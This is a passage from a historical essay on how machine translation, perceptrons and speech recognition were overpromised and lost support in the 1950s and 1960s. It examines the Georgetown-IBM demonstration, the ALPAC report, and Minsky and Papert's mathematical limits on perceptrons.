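# Machine translation, neural networks and speech recognition: three fields dismissed after overpromising that later succeeded

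## What was promised in translation, neural networks and speech, 1949–1965

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one language to another. Speech recognition turns spoken words into written ones. A neural network is a machine or program made of many simple units whose connections change as it works through examples, so nobody has to write rules for the task. By 1958 American researchers were working on all three, and each had attracted large promises.

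Between 1966 and 1976 each field lost much of its funding and standing in the United States. Translation lost support first, after ALPAC, a government advisory committee, reported on it in 1966. All three fields later succeeded, using methods that their critics had not considered or had thought hopeless. People in artificial intelligence call a period of reduced funding and belief an "AI winter". Accounts generally agree that one began in the late 1980s, and many add another in the 1970s. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, disputes the earlier one. Overcorrection is a narrower term for a loss of belief or support that follows a disappointment and is larger than the evidence warranted. Whether these fields suffered an overcorrection depends partly on what people had promised and what the early machines could do.

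### Weaver's memorandum

Most of the first researchers in machine translation got the idea, directly or indirectly, from a memorandum by Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation. He sent the twelve-page document to some 30 acquaintances in July 1949. John Hutchins, the field's main historian, calls it probably the most influential publication of the early years, and his *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* (1999) credits it with directly prompting research.

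Weaver's *Translation* (1949) began from wartime code-breaking. A colleague had told him of a cryptographer who deciphered a Turkish message without knowing Turkish or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver reasoned that a Russian article might really be an English one "coded in some strange symbols". He had suggested this to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician, in 1947. Wiener thought that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any mechanical scheme to be very hopeful.

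Weaver's memorandum proposed four approaches. The first was to use context. A reader who sees the word "fast" alone cannot tell whether it means "rapid" or "motionless", but one who also sees N words on either side usually can, if N is large enough. Weaver wanted someone to measure how large N had to be for different kinds of writing. The second approach relied on a 1943 theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had shown that a network of a certain form could deduce any valid conclusion from a finite set of premises. Weaver argued that translation is therefore at least formally solvable, so far as language is logical. The third was to apply Claude Shannon's new statistical theory of communication, which covered cryptography. The fourth, which Weaver thought the most promising, was to look for structure common to all languages, so that a translator could go from Chinese to this shared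 structure and from there to Arabic.

Weaver's promise was modest. He apologised for his probable naivety, gave no date, and was pessimistic about translating literature. He wrote that "perfect" translation was "almost surely unattainable", but that a process with a known percentage of error was almost surely attainable. That statistical view was closer to the methods that eventually worked than most of the field's work over the next twenty years.

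### Dictionaries, rules and the demonstration of 1954

The first practical proposals concerned dictionary lookup. Andrew Booth and Richard Richens in Britain suggested that a machine search its memory for a word and, if it found nothing, drop the last letter and try again until something matched. "Running" would lead to "run", and a separate table would then give the function of the ending. *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2005) describes the earliest systems as mostly large bilingual dictionaries of this sort, with some rules for ordering the output words.

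Leon Dostert, who had organised the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, went to the first conference on machine translation, at MIT in 1952, as a sceptic and left wanting an experiment. He ran the languages institute at Georgetown University in Washington, and his friend Thomas J. Watson, the founder of IBM, agreed to collaborate. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, worked out the rules and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. The audience of scientists and officials saw more than sixty sentences translated, one every six or seven seconds.

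The program had 250 dictionary entries (word stems and endings) and six rules. Hutchins explains how the program used them in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Each entry carried up to three numerical tags, and the rules determined which tags the program looked for in neighbouring entries. For example, the stem *ugl-* belongs to the Russian words for both "coal" and "angle". Its first tag, 121, made the program check the next entry for 221, which selected the first English word, or 222, which selected the second. In *ugla*, the ending *-a* carried 222, so the program chose "angle". The ending also carried 131, which made the program check the previous entry for 23. It found none, so it put the ending's English equivalent, "of", before the noun, producing "of angle".

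*The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954* (Garvin, 1967) describes how the team split a few translation problems into separate variables and wrote each of the six rules to deal with one of them. The system had no grammatical categories such as noun, verb or subject. The team chose the sentences first and stocked the dictionary with only the words they needed. Most of the sentences came from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns ("They produce starch out of potatoes"). None was negative, a question or longer than one clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person.

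The sentences on general subjects, which the newspapers preferred, relied more on special coding. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes". The program printed "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" because Garvin had given the entry for "Vladimir" a tag that selected "appears". In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, the tag that selected "constitutes" was on "compounds", although that word is not the subject of the verb. Members of the Georgetown group later denied that the demonstration was a deception, arguing that the program did run and generate the translations. Hutchins accepts that defence only for the chemistry sentences, where others with the same patterns could have been added. He writes that the general sentences came from dictionary entries and codes designed for this one occasion, with no prospect of wider coverage, and the tag on "Vladimir"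 supports his claim.

In IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He guessed that 100 rules would be enough for a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM told Plumb (1954), of the *New York Times*, that the company would design a special translating machine and have it ready within three to five years. Dostert told Ubell (1954), of the *New York Herald Tribune*, that machines would read printed Russian without punched cards in about the same time.

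Dostert called the event a "Kitty Hawk" of translation, after the Wright brothers' first flights, and cautioned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. Most reporters mentioned the small vocabulary and the Kitty Hawk remark along with the forecast. One went much further, expecting the machine eventually to cope with a sentence about a woman who taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework. Hutchins did not find that claim in any other paper and suspects that the journalist made it up.

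The hedges had disappeared by 1955, when Dostert wrote in a paper that the experiment had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation" and had shown no need for post-editing, the correction of machine output by a person. Sixty hand-picked sentences could not support these claims, and the need for post-editing became one of ALPAC's main arguments eleven years later. Other research groups objected to announcing research through newspapers and to showing such an obviously incomplete system. But the demonstration brought in money, which was what Dostert most wanted, and prompted new projects in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union, where the KGB backed the work. Georgetown's researchers examined the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

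### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, was interested in how brains learn. His perceptron developed from the idealised nerve cell that McCulloch and Pitts had described in the 1943 work Weaver cited. The Office of Naval Research's *Research Reviews* (1958) explained to Navy readers that a neuron "fires" if enough of its exciting inputs are active, and that the number needed is its threshold.

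Rosenblatt let the inputs differ in importance and let the machine learn by how much. Suppose that each input x is 1 if a light sensor is lit and 0 if it is dark, and that each sensor has a weight w. The perceptron answers "yes" if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

where θ is the threshold. Learning means changing the weights after a mistake. With weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, a threshold of 0.4, and only the first two sensors lit, the sum is 0.3 and the answer is "no". If the right answer was "yes", the procedure raises the weights of the lit sensors, say by 0.1 each. The sum becomes 0.5 and the machine now gets this picture right. It then goes on to the next example, which may push some of the same weights back down.

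On 7 July 1958 Rosenblatt and the Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work, showed the perceptron to the press in Washington as a program running on an IBM 704. The *New York Times* headline the next day was "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". People usually picture a different machine, the Mark I Perceptron, which had a grid of 400 light sensors, as Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes.

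The claims in the coverage went far beyond pictures on a grid. According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), a blog history, the Navy promised a machine that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes a similar claim to Rosenblatt himself, that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and knew that they existed. So it is not clear how much came from the scientist and how much from his sponsor. The talk of reproduction was less eccentric in 1958 than it seems now. The same July issue of the Navy's magazine reported on a University of Michigan group's theoretical study, partly funded by the Navy, of whether a machine could build a copy of itself from spare parts.

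The hardware could recognise only a few shapes. According to the same blog history, the Mark I told squares from circles with 99.8 per cent accuracy and learned to separate the letters X and E from 20 examples. I would treat those figures with some caution, since they come from a secondary account, but even at face value they concern pairs of simple shapes. In 1969, a mathematical critique addressed what a perceptron could not learn.

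Rosenblatt's rivals were no more careful in their predictions. His approach, connectionism, models intelligence with networks of simple learning units, while theirs, symbolic AI, uses programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, declared in 1960 that machines would be able to take over any human function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years".

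### Spoken digits

Speech recognition had no comparable press event. Its best-known early machine was a recogniser for the spoken digits "oh" to "nine", which Davis, Biddulph and Balashek of Bell Telephone Laboratories described in 1952. *Machine recognition of human language*, Lindgren's March 1965 survey for electrical engineers, explains how it worked. When someone speaks a vowel, the sound energy gathers at certain frequencies, called formants, which correspond roughly to resonances of the vocal tract. The machine followed the two lowest formants. Plotting the first against the second produces a line with a different shape for "three" than for "seven". The machine compared the incoming pattern with ten stored ones and chose the best match.

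The circuit got 97 to 99 per cent of digits right after engineers had adjusted it to a particular speaker, but only 50 to 60 per cent for speakers it had not been adjusted to. A 1958 successor was almost perfect for the speaker it was adjusted to, and others of the same sex could reach 90 per cent by changing their voices to suit it.

Later researchers score speech systems by word error rate, which is the number of words the system substituted, omitted or inserted, divided by the number the speaker said. If someone says "send the report to Anna" and the machine prints "send report to an Anna", it has omitted one word and inserted one, so the rate is 2/5, or 40 per cent. A recogniser that is given one digit at a time can only make substitutions, so the Bell figures amount to an error rate of 1 to 3 per cent for a familiar voice and 40 to 50 per cent for an unfamiliar one. The Bell figures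 don't measure performance on running speech, where the machine must also detect where one word stops and the next begins.

The promise in speech recognition was more a shared expectation than an announcement. Lindgren reports that from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, researchers believed automatic recognition would quickly follow once they could break the acoustic signal into its basic parts, and that larger vocabularies would need only larger machines. These beliefs proved wrong for continuous speech by many speakers, because the same sound varied so much from person to person, and with each person's mood, that pattern matching failed.

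In 1959 Peter Denes and D. B. Fry added to their speech recogniser a table of how likely each sound was to follow another, and multiplied these likelihoods by the evidence from the microphone. The machine identified single sounds hardly any better, but it got twice as many whole words right. The table was a small forerunner of the language model, which gives the probability of a sequence of words. The recogniser covered only four vowels and nine consonants, and in 1965 Lindgren still knew of no machine that could handle continuous speech and expected none before the end of the decade.

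### Who paid

The 1954 demonstration won Georgetown funding from the Central Intelligence Agency, whose director, Allen Dulles, was a good friend of Dostert. The agency passed the money through the National Science Foundation, a civilian funder of American research. It gave some $400,000 over three years at first, and later nearly $1.5 million. The Navy paid for Rosenblatt's laboratory, starting in July 1957 according to Kube-Dojo's *The Perceptron*. Bell Laboratories belonged to the telephone company and could pay for its own digit recognisers, so speech research depended at first on one firm's willingness to keep funding it.

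Researchers had few alternatives to military funding. Military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of all federal research and development money in the 1950s, and computers were expensive: the IBM 701 cost $15,000 a month to rent. According to the history column in Communications of the ACM, artificial intelligence was so exposed to changes of mind in government for three reasons: a handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the work, they needed large computers, and for decades they produced little that a commercial buyer would want. Researchers therefore had to persuade a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close, which gave them a constant reason to promise too much. Depending on so few sponsors also meant that one unfavourable judgement could affect almost all the funding at once.

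Translation was the first field to face that judgement. Dostert's five years ended in 1959, and researchers kept finding ambiguities of meaning that they had no straightforward way to resolve. By 1964 the sponsors, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA, were worried enough to set up a committee, ALPAC. The NSF and the CIA had also funded the work at Georgetown.

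## The ALPAC report and American machine translation, 1960–1975

### The box in the pen

The best-known argument against machine translation came from one of the first people to work on it, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. He believed that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on the subject. Late in 1958 he toured nearly all the main American research groups. He reported to the Office of Naval Research in *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (1959), which he then enlarged and published as *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). The enlarged version estimated that yearly spending on the subject had grown from little more than $10,000 in 1952 to $3 million in 1958. Many of the groups were still working towards a goal he thought unreasonable.

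He called that goal fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning output as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human help. His case against it, in an appendix that also circulates separately as *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), rests on a four-sentence story. In the first two sentences, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The third is "The box was in the pen," and in the fourth John is very happy.

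"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator has to know which. When a text says that a toy box is in the pen, readers of English immediately understand that the pen is a playpen. Grammar does not settle the choice, since both kinds of pen are nouns that can follow "in the". Dostert, the organiser of the 1954 demonstration, had listed seven ways of working out what a word means in context, and none of them settled it either. Readers know roughly how big these objects are, so they know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. No dictionary or program of the time contained that knowledge.

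Weaver had argued in 1949 that anyone who could see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word could decide its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who use their knowledge of the world, but that Weaver had assumed without argument that it was also true of computers. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that chose a meaning from the nearby words would find "inkstand" in both sentences and pick the writing pen each time, which would be wrong for the second sentence.

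His colleagues usually proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. He added that the facts a person knows are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, and infers these facts when needed instead of storing them. A translating machine would have to make the same inferences in the same circumstances, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to do this.

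Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur and that a whole scientific article might contain none. His conclusion required only that they occur sometimes, because a service offering human-quality translation must then pay a person to check all its output. He also thought that partial success had misled the field about how much work remained. A Russian sentence of twenty words may have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three possible renderings for each of the other four, only 81 versions remain, and the job looks nearly done. Bar-Hillel expected the last fifth to take many times the effort of the first four-fifths.

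The example shows that some translations depend on knowledge of the world. Bar-Hillel had little evidence that a machine could never have that knowledge, except that nobody had a plan for it in 1960. This supported the claim in his appendix, where he ruled out the goal "for the foreseeable future", but not the stronger one in his main text, where he described the same argument as an almost complete demonstration that the goal was unattainable "altogether".

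He wanted the work to continue. He thought that commercial services that split the job between a machine and a post-editor could open within a few years, once someone had built a reliable machine for reading print and a large team had compiled the dictionaries. When the program was unsure, he wanted it to print several renderings and let the post-editor choose. He objected strongly to programs that would print only the most frequent rendering, because their smooth sentences would hide their mistakes. Later statistical systems, which choose the most probable rendering, resemble the programs he objected to.

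Anthony Oettinger, who ran translation research at Harvard, broadly accepted this criticism. Oettinger (1963) blamed the popularity of fully automatic translation on zealous promoters in both the West and the Soviet bloc and on wishful thinking among the people who hoped to use it. A year later he was a member of ALPAC.

### The committee and its two grounds for support

The three sponsoring agencies had formed a joint group to coordinate their language projects, and the group wanted independent advice. In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee, and ALPAC first met in April 1964. Its chairman was John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who would criticize speech recognition in 1969. The other members were the psychologist John Carroll of Harvard, the linguists Eric Hamp of Chicago and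 Charles Hockett of Cornell, the computer scientist Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, David Hays of the RAND Corporation, and Oettinger. Hockett resigned before the committee wrote its report.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that Hays and Oettinger had both given up machine translation research, disillusioned with its progress. So nobody on the committee was working on the subject when it met. Several active researchers gave evidence, however, including Garvin, the linguist who had written the rules for the 1954 demonstration.

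The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) began with the two grounds on which a government agency could justify paying for work on machine translation. On scientific grounds, an agency could support research in an intellectually challenging field that was broadly relevant to its mission. On practical grounds, it could support work that clearly promised early savings, a substantial improvement in performance or an answer to an operational need. The committee concluded that agencies had paid for much of the work on practical grounds, and it judged machine translation by that standard.

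Research that might pay off in twenty years could be justified only as science, and the committee thought the work's scientific value lay mainly in what it had taught linguists. The practical standard made the need for translation as important as its quality, so the committee spent the first half of its report on human translators.

The committee found a surplus of translators. The United States Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government agency that sent work out to specialists at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Some translators worked for $6 per 1,000 words or less. Forty-five information offices, most of them in government, had told Congress that a lack of translators limited their work, so the committee wrote to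 them again. Of the 25 that replied, nine clearly confirmed the complaint. Seven of those nine blamed a lack of authorised posts, and only one blamed a lack of qualified people.

Translation was also a small industry. The government spent about $13 million a year on it, and the committee saw little sense in mechanising an "already economically depressed industry" with fewer than 5,000 workers. Most of the world's physics papers were already in English, and studies suggested that scientists could learn to read Russian in their own fields in 200 hours or less.

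The committee had some evidence of unmet demand for translation. Scientists in government agencies could order translations made in Israel, Poland and Yugoslavia, which the United States paid for with foreign currency it could not spend elsewhere. The scientists asked for five times as many as the programme could supply. The committee dismissed this evidence on the grounds that people always want more of anything free. But a good translating machine might have made translation almost free, and the committee had measured demand only at the prices human translators charged.

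### Reading tests, ratings and costs

The committee defined machine translation as converting machine-readable text into useful text in another language without human translation or editing. By that definition, it found no machine translation of general scientific text, because every organisation that produced usable translations employed post-editors. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, it resorted to post-editing, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

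The committee printed samples from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology, all produced after November 1964. The Air Force's system included "seeds of highest plants, microorganisms, cages of different fabrics in culture" in its list of experimental material. The last item should have been cells of different tissues. The Russian word for "cell" also means "cage", and the word for "tissue" also means "fabric". The other three systems used "cells". One of them, from the Bunker-Ramo Corporation, printed both "tissues" and "cloth" and gave alternatives for dozens of other words, leaving the reader to choose. Bar-Hillel had recommended this for post-editors, but the committee found it bothersome in a text for ordinary readers.

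D. B. Orr and V. H. Small of the American Institutes for Research had measured how well people could use the Air Force's machine translations. Some subjects read human translations of Russian documents, some read raw machine output and some read post-edited output. The table compares the results of the two machine output groups with those of the people who read the human translations.

| Text | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
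|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers of raw output kept most of their comprehension but lost a quarter or more of it, which is serious for anyone relying on the text. Post-editing made readers faster and more accurate in both subjects, but it hardly improved comprehension in the earth sciences.

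Carroll ran the committee's own experiment and described it in Appendix 10. He collected six English translations, three by people and three by machines, of passages from a Russian book about machines and thought. His raters were 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and 18 English speakers who read scientific Russian well. Each rater judged 144 sentences in random order and never saw two translations of the same sentence. The raters knew that machines had produced some of the translations but not which ones.

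The raters first scored each translated sentence for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. To measure fidelity, Carroll then had them read the original (or, for the undergraduates, a careful English version of it) and score how much it added to what the translation had conveyed. A high score meant that the translation had lost or distorted much of the original's meaning.

The undergraduates' intelligibility scores averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for the human translations and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the machine translations. Carroll had defined a score of 5 as meaning that a sentence's general idea is "intelligible only after considerable study". The fidelity scores ranked the translations in almost the same order. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones, so only the averages clearly separated the two groups. Carroll expected machines to improve and suggested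 using his scales to track how close they came to human translators.

His raters also timed themselves, and the committee concluded from those times that people needed twice as long to read raw machine output as to read a human translation. Appendix 9 uses this figure to calculate when raw output would save money. Per 1,000 Russian words, the saving S is

S = Cₕ − Cₘ − W × N × (Tₘ − Tₕ)

where Cₕ and Cₘ are the costs of human and machine translation, W is what an hour of a reader's time costs, N is the number of readers, and Tₘ and Tₕ are the hours that each reader needs for the machine's version and the human one. JPRS charged the equivalent of $21.60 and the machine cost $7.63, so the machine started $13.97 ahead. A reader cost $10 an hour and needed 0.16 hours instead of 0.08, so each reader used up $0.80 of that advantage. It ran out between the 17th and the 18th reader. One agency routinely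 printed 175 copies of about 90 per cent of its translations, and with 175 readers the machine's version would lose more than $125 for every 1,000 words.

The result depends heavily on the reading times. Orr and Small had found that readers of raw output were 21 per cent slower, which is far less than Carroll's doubling. Using their figure in the same formula moves the break-even point to between 65 and 85 readers. That is still well below 175, but 175 copies aren't necessarily 175 readers, and the committee itself suspected that agencies were paying for translations nobody read. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the cost of readers' misunderstandings. The committee said it lacked much of the data and offered its estimates "with diffidence".

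ALPAC's case against post-edited machine translation was stronger. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for translations that took 109 days on average, while JPRS charged $21.60 and guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Seven judges, six of them science editors, ranked ten translations without knowing where they came from. The five from JPRS averaged 470 points, and the four post-edited machine translations averaged 355. A statistical test could not rule out chance as the cause of the overall difference between the two agencies. Almost all the judges agreed that the worst of the ten was an unedited draft by a human translator.

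The committee also had 23 translators translate one Russian passage and post-edit a machine translation of another. Eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one gave an answer between "easier" and "the same". The translators averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks, but the four fastest produced 34 per cent less when they post-edited, while the four slowest produced 37 per cent more. An agency with many slow translators might have gained from using machine output.

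Little of this reached the main text, where the committee quoted at length a translator who had found post-editing as slow as translating from scratch. Hutchins objects that the committee stressed the negative side of an inconclusive study. In May 1965 Pierce had sent his colleagues a harsher draft, under the name of the NAS-NRC committee (the academy and its National Research Council), which stated that post-editing took longer than translation. In the published report this became "as long as", which fits the measurements.

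### What the committee recommended

The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It could not rule out a breakthrough but thought one very unlikely. Its report included a statement by Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT. Yngve agreed that machine output was useless without post-editing and that post-editing made the process slow and probably uneconomical. But he was convinced that full automation would one day be "feasible and economical". He said it required basic knowledge that nobody yet had, and that how soon anyone would acquire it was "anybody's guess". He reasoned that if full automation proved possible, rapid advances in computers would make it cheap enough.

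Yngve's forecast does not contradict the committee's, since he gave no date and the committee was judging what agencies could expect soon. In a 1964 paper he had written that the field had reached a "semantic barrier" and that a machine would have to understand what it was translating, a view close to Bar-Hillel's. He added that some researchers were "pressing forward undaunted". The committee approved of continuing the work "in the name of science", as long as nobody justified it by an expected improvement in practical translation.

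The ALPAC report recommended that agencies fund computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. The list of topics included "experiments in translation, with machine aids or without", so researchers could still study machine translation with this funding. The report also recommended spending money to improve ordinary translation through better ways of measuring quality, fewer delays, and reference works and machine aids for translators.

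The committee thought machine aids had much better prospects than automatic translation. At a West German military translation agency in Mannheim, translators underlined the English technical terms they wanted to look up, and a computer printed a list of German equivalents in the order of the text. In a small trial, translators using conventional dictionaries took 66 per cent longer on average than those with the list, which also cut errors by a third.

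In July 1966, before the report was published, Harvey Brooks wrote of a fear at the academy that officials who read it in isolation might end support for computational linguistics too. Brooks, who chaired the academy's committee on science and public policy, therefore attached a statement by Pierce. It asked the National Science Foundation to pay for work in computational linguistics at four or five centres, at $600,000 or $700,000 a year each. Pierce explained that small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive". His total of $2.5 to $3 million a year was more than the government had been spending on machine translation, which ALPAC put at about $2 million a year over the previous decade.

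### How people read the report

Few readers remembered that request. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial government funding of machine translation in the United States for some twenty years and persuaded the public and other scientists that the field was hopeless. For years afterwards, an interest in the subject was "almost shameful" and something to keep quiet about. The report discussed machine translation directly in only one short chapter and four appendices.

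The blog post *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008) takes its title from the committee's praise of computational linguistics and quotes a colleague who had forgotten that the report contained anything so positive. The post also criticizes this positive part, because the committee expected progress to come from detailed theories of grammar. The methods that later advanced translation used ideas from communication theory, which someone from Bell Laboratories might have been expected to think of.

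Hutchins agrees with much of the report. He accepts that the output was poor and did not seem to justify the money, and that translators needed machine aids. He criticizes what the committee compared and whom it considered.

After four samples of machine translation from the 1960s, the ALPAC report printed some of the sentences that the Georgetown-IBM program had produced in 1954, and invited readers to notice that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins calls this perhaps a major flaw. The newer systems had to translate general text that nobody had prepared for them, while the 1954 program could handle only sentences its makers had chosen. The committee also did not mention that two of the four newer systems were still experimental. It did know the limits of the 1954 program, and described the early sentences as "simple, or selected" and "deceptively encouraging". The comparison was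 reasonable as a warning against demonstrations, but a reader in a hurry would conclude that ten years of research had made translation worse.

Hutchins also complains that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies, and almost only translation from Russian into English. I think he is clearly right about the consequences, though the committee was answering its sponsors' question. Its own evidence shows how little the findings applied elsewhere. It noted that English-speaking scientists need translations less than any others, so the need was greater in other countries. The European Coal and Steel Community, whose computerised glossaries the committee admired, had to translate among four official languages. Hutchins blames the report for encouraging an insular attitude in the United States while research went on in Europe and Japan.

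Hutchins's third criticism concerns money. The committee said the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation "and closely related subjects" in ten years, and people have quoted the figure ever since, often without the last part. Hutchins went through the list of grants and put spending on American translation research nearer $12–13 million. He excluded about $35,000 for conferences, $59,000 for ALPAC itself, $101,250 for a group in Cambridge, England, and $1.36 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania.

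Those items come to less than $1.6 million. Most of the difference comes from his estimate that up to two-thirds of the Air Force's $9.6 million went on developing computer equipment. The committee's list gives only yearly totals for the Air Force, so his figure is less certain than the rest of his argument. The committee had its own doubts about the total. Pierce's draft put it at $15 million, and the published report acknowledges that each sponsor decided for itself what to count. Hutchins still thinks the committee was right to say that the government had got a poor return.

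### Which projects ended, and when

The report did not end every American project, and some had already ended. The projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown, whose system the committee criticised by name, received no funding after 1963, but by then it had installed working systems at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a European atomic research centre in Italy.

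Support had not collapsed everywhere by 1966, however. The Air Force's spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to just over $2 million in 1964, when its translation service became fully operational, and dropped to $680,000 the next year. The National Science Foundation was still making large grants while the committee was at work. In May 1965 it gave $294,000 to Yngve, who had moved to the University of Chicago, and in June it gave $244,000 to Wayne State University in Detroit. The sponsors were already uneasy, but it is hard to argue that the field had lost its funding before the report appeared.

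Harry Josselson's project at Wayne State lasted until 1972. At the University of Texas, Winfred Lehmann, who had given evidence to the committee, and Rolf Stachowitz kept their project going until 1975, and it started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. The Texas group returned to fully automatic high-quality translation, the goal that Bar-Hillel had rejected. Its 1971 feasibility study on the subject included his *Some reflections on the present outlook for high-quality machine translation* (1971). Peter Toma, whose company had supplied one of the four samples in the committee's report, later developed Systran, one of the most widely used translation systems of the following decades.

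Researchers continued to worry that a new committee might do the same thing. At a conference at Stanford in 1984, Margaret King introduced a panel discussion on that possibility, and in the proceedings she asked, "When is the next ALPAC report due?"

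## The mathematical case against perceptrons, 1969

The best-known case against perceptrons came from two mathematicians at MIT, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, rather than from a review committee. Minsky, a founder of symbolic AI, had worked on neural networks himself and given them up. Papert, a South African, had worked on learning with the psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva. Around the time Papert came to MIT in 1963, the two decided to study the limits of the perceptron. They printed their main results in 1967 and published their book in 1969.

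Rosenblatt claimed that if any setting of the weights makes a perceptron give the right answers, his learning procedure will find such a setting. Minsky did not believe this at first, but it was correct. The theorem does not show which tasks have such a setting, and Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, remarked that they could find nothing about this in the large literature on perceptrons.

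### Exclusive-or and the order of a property

Exclusive-or is the task of answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that a single threshold unit could do it, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

- Both off, answer "no": 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first on, answer "yes": w₁ > θ
- Only the second on, answer "yes": w₂ > θ
- Both on, answer "no": w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

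Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is zero or more, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

Minsky and Papert gave the same argument for the opposite task, answering "yes" when the two inputs match. They called the example "almost trivial" and used it to introduce a more general method.

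They needed one because Rosenblatt's machine was more than a single threshold unit. According to Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020), an essay on the perceptron's history, the Mark I had 512 "association units" between its 400 light sensors and its eight output units. Each association unit was connected more or less at random to at most 40 sensors. Only the weights between the association units and the output units changed during learning.

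Minsky and Papert's definition of a perceptron covers this design and many others. A perceptron applies a fixed set of tests to a picture, each checking a yes-or-no condition on some of its points, and combines the results in a weighted vote. The tests need some limit, because a single test that covered the whole picture could solve the problem by itself. Minsky and Papert therefore defined the *order* of a property as the smallest number k for which a weighted vote can compute the property from tests that each cover at most k points.

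Exclusive-or has order 2. Adding a test for "both on" to the two inputs is enough, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is greater than 0 only when exactly one input is on. Some properties that look much harder also have a low order. A figure is convex if it has no dents or holes, and a perceptron can detect this with tests of three points each. Each test checks whether two points are in the figure while the point midway between them is not. If this is true for any test, the figure is not convex. So convexity has an order of at most 3, however large the picture is.

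### Parity, connectedness and the size of the weights

Parity is the question of whether the number of lit points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that its order equals the number of points in the picture, so at least one test must cover every point.

The proof relies on symmetry. They first showed that any perceptron can be rewritten, without raising its order, so that every test asks "are all of these points lit?" Shuffling the points does not change how many are lit. Averaging the weights over all possible shuffles therefore gives another perceptron that computes parity, and in this one all tests that cover the same number of points have the same weight. If n points are lit, its total is

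b₀ + b₁n + b₂n(n − 1)/2 + …

where bⱼ is the weight on tests of j points, and the number multiplying it is the number of such tests that n lit points satisfy. If no test covers more than k points, this is a polynomial in n of degree at most k. For parity it must be above the threshold when n is 1, 3, 5 and so on, and not above it when n is 0, 2, 4 and so on. In a picture of N points it therefore has to cross the threshold N times. A polynomial of degree k can do that at most k times, so k must be at least N. With two points this is exclusive-or again, since a straight line cannot rise above a level and come back down.

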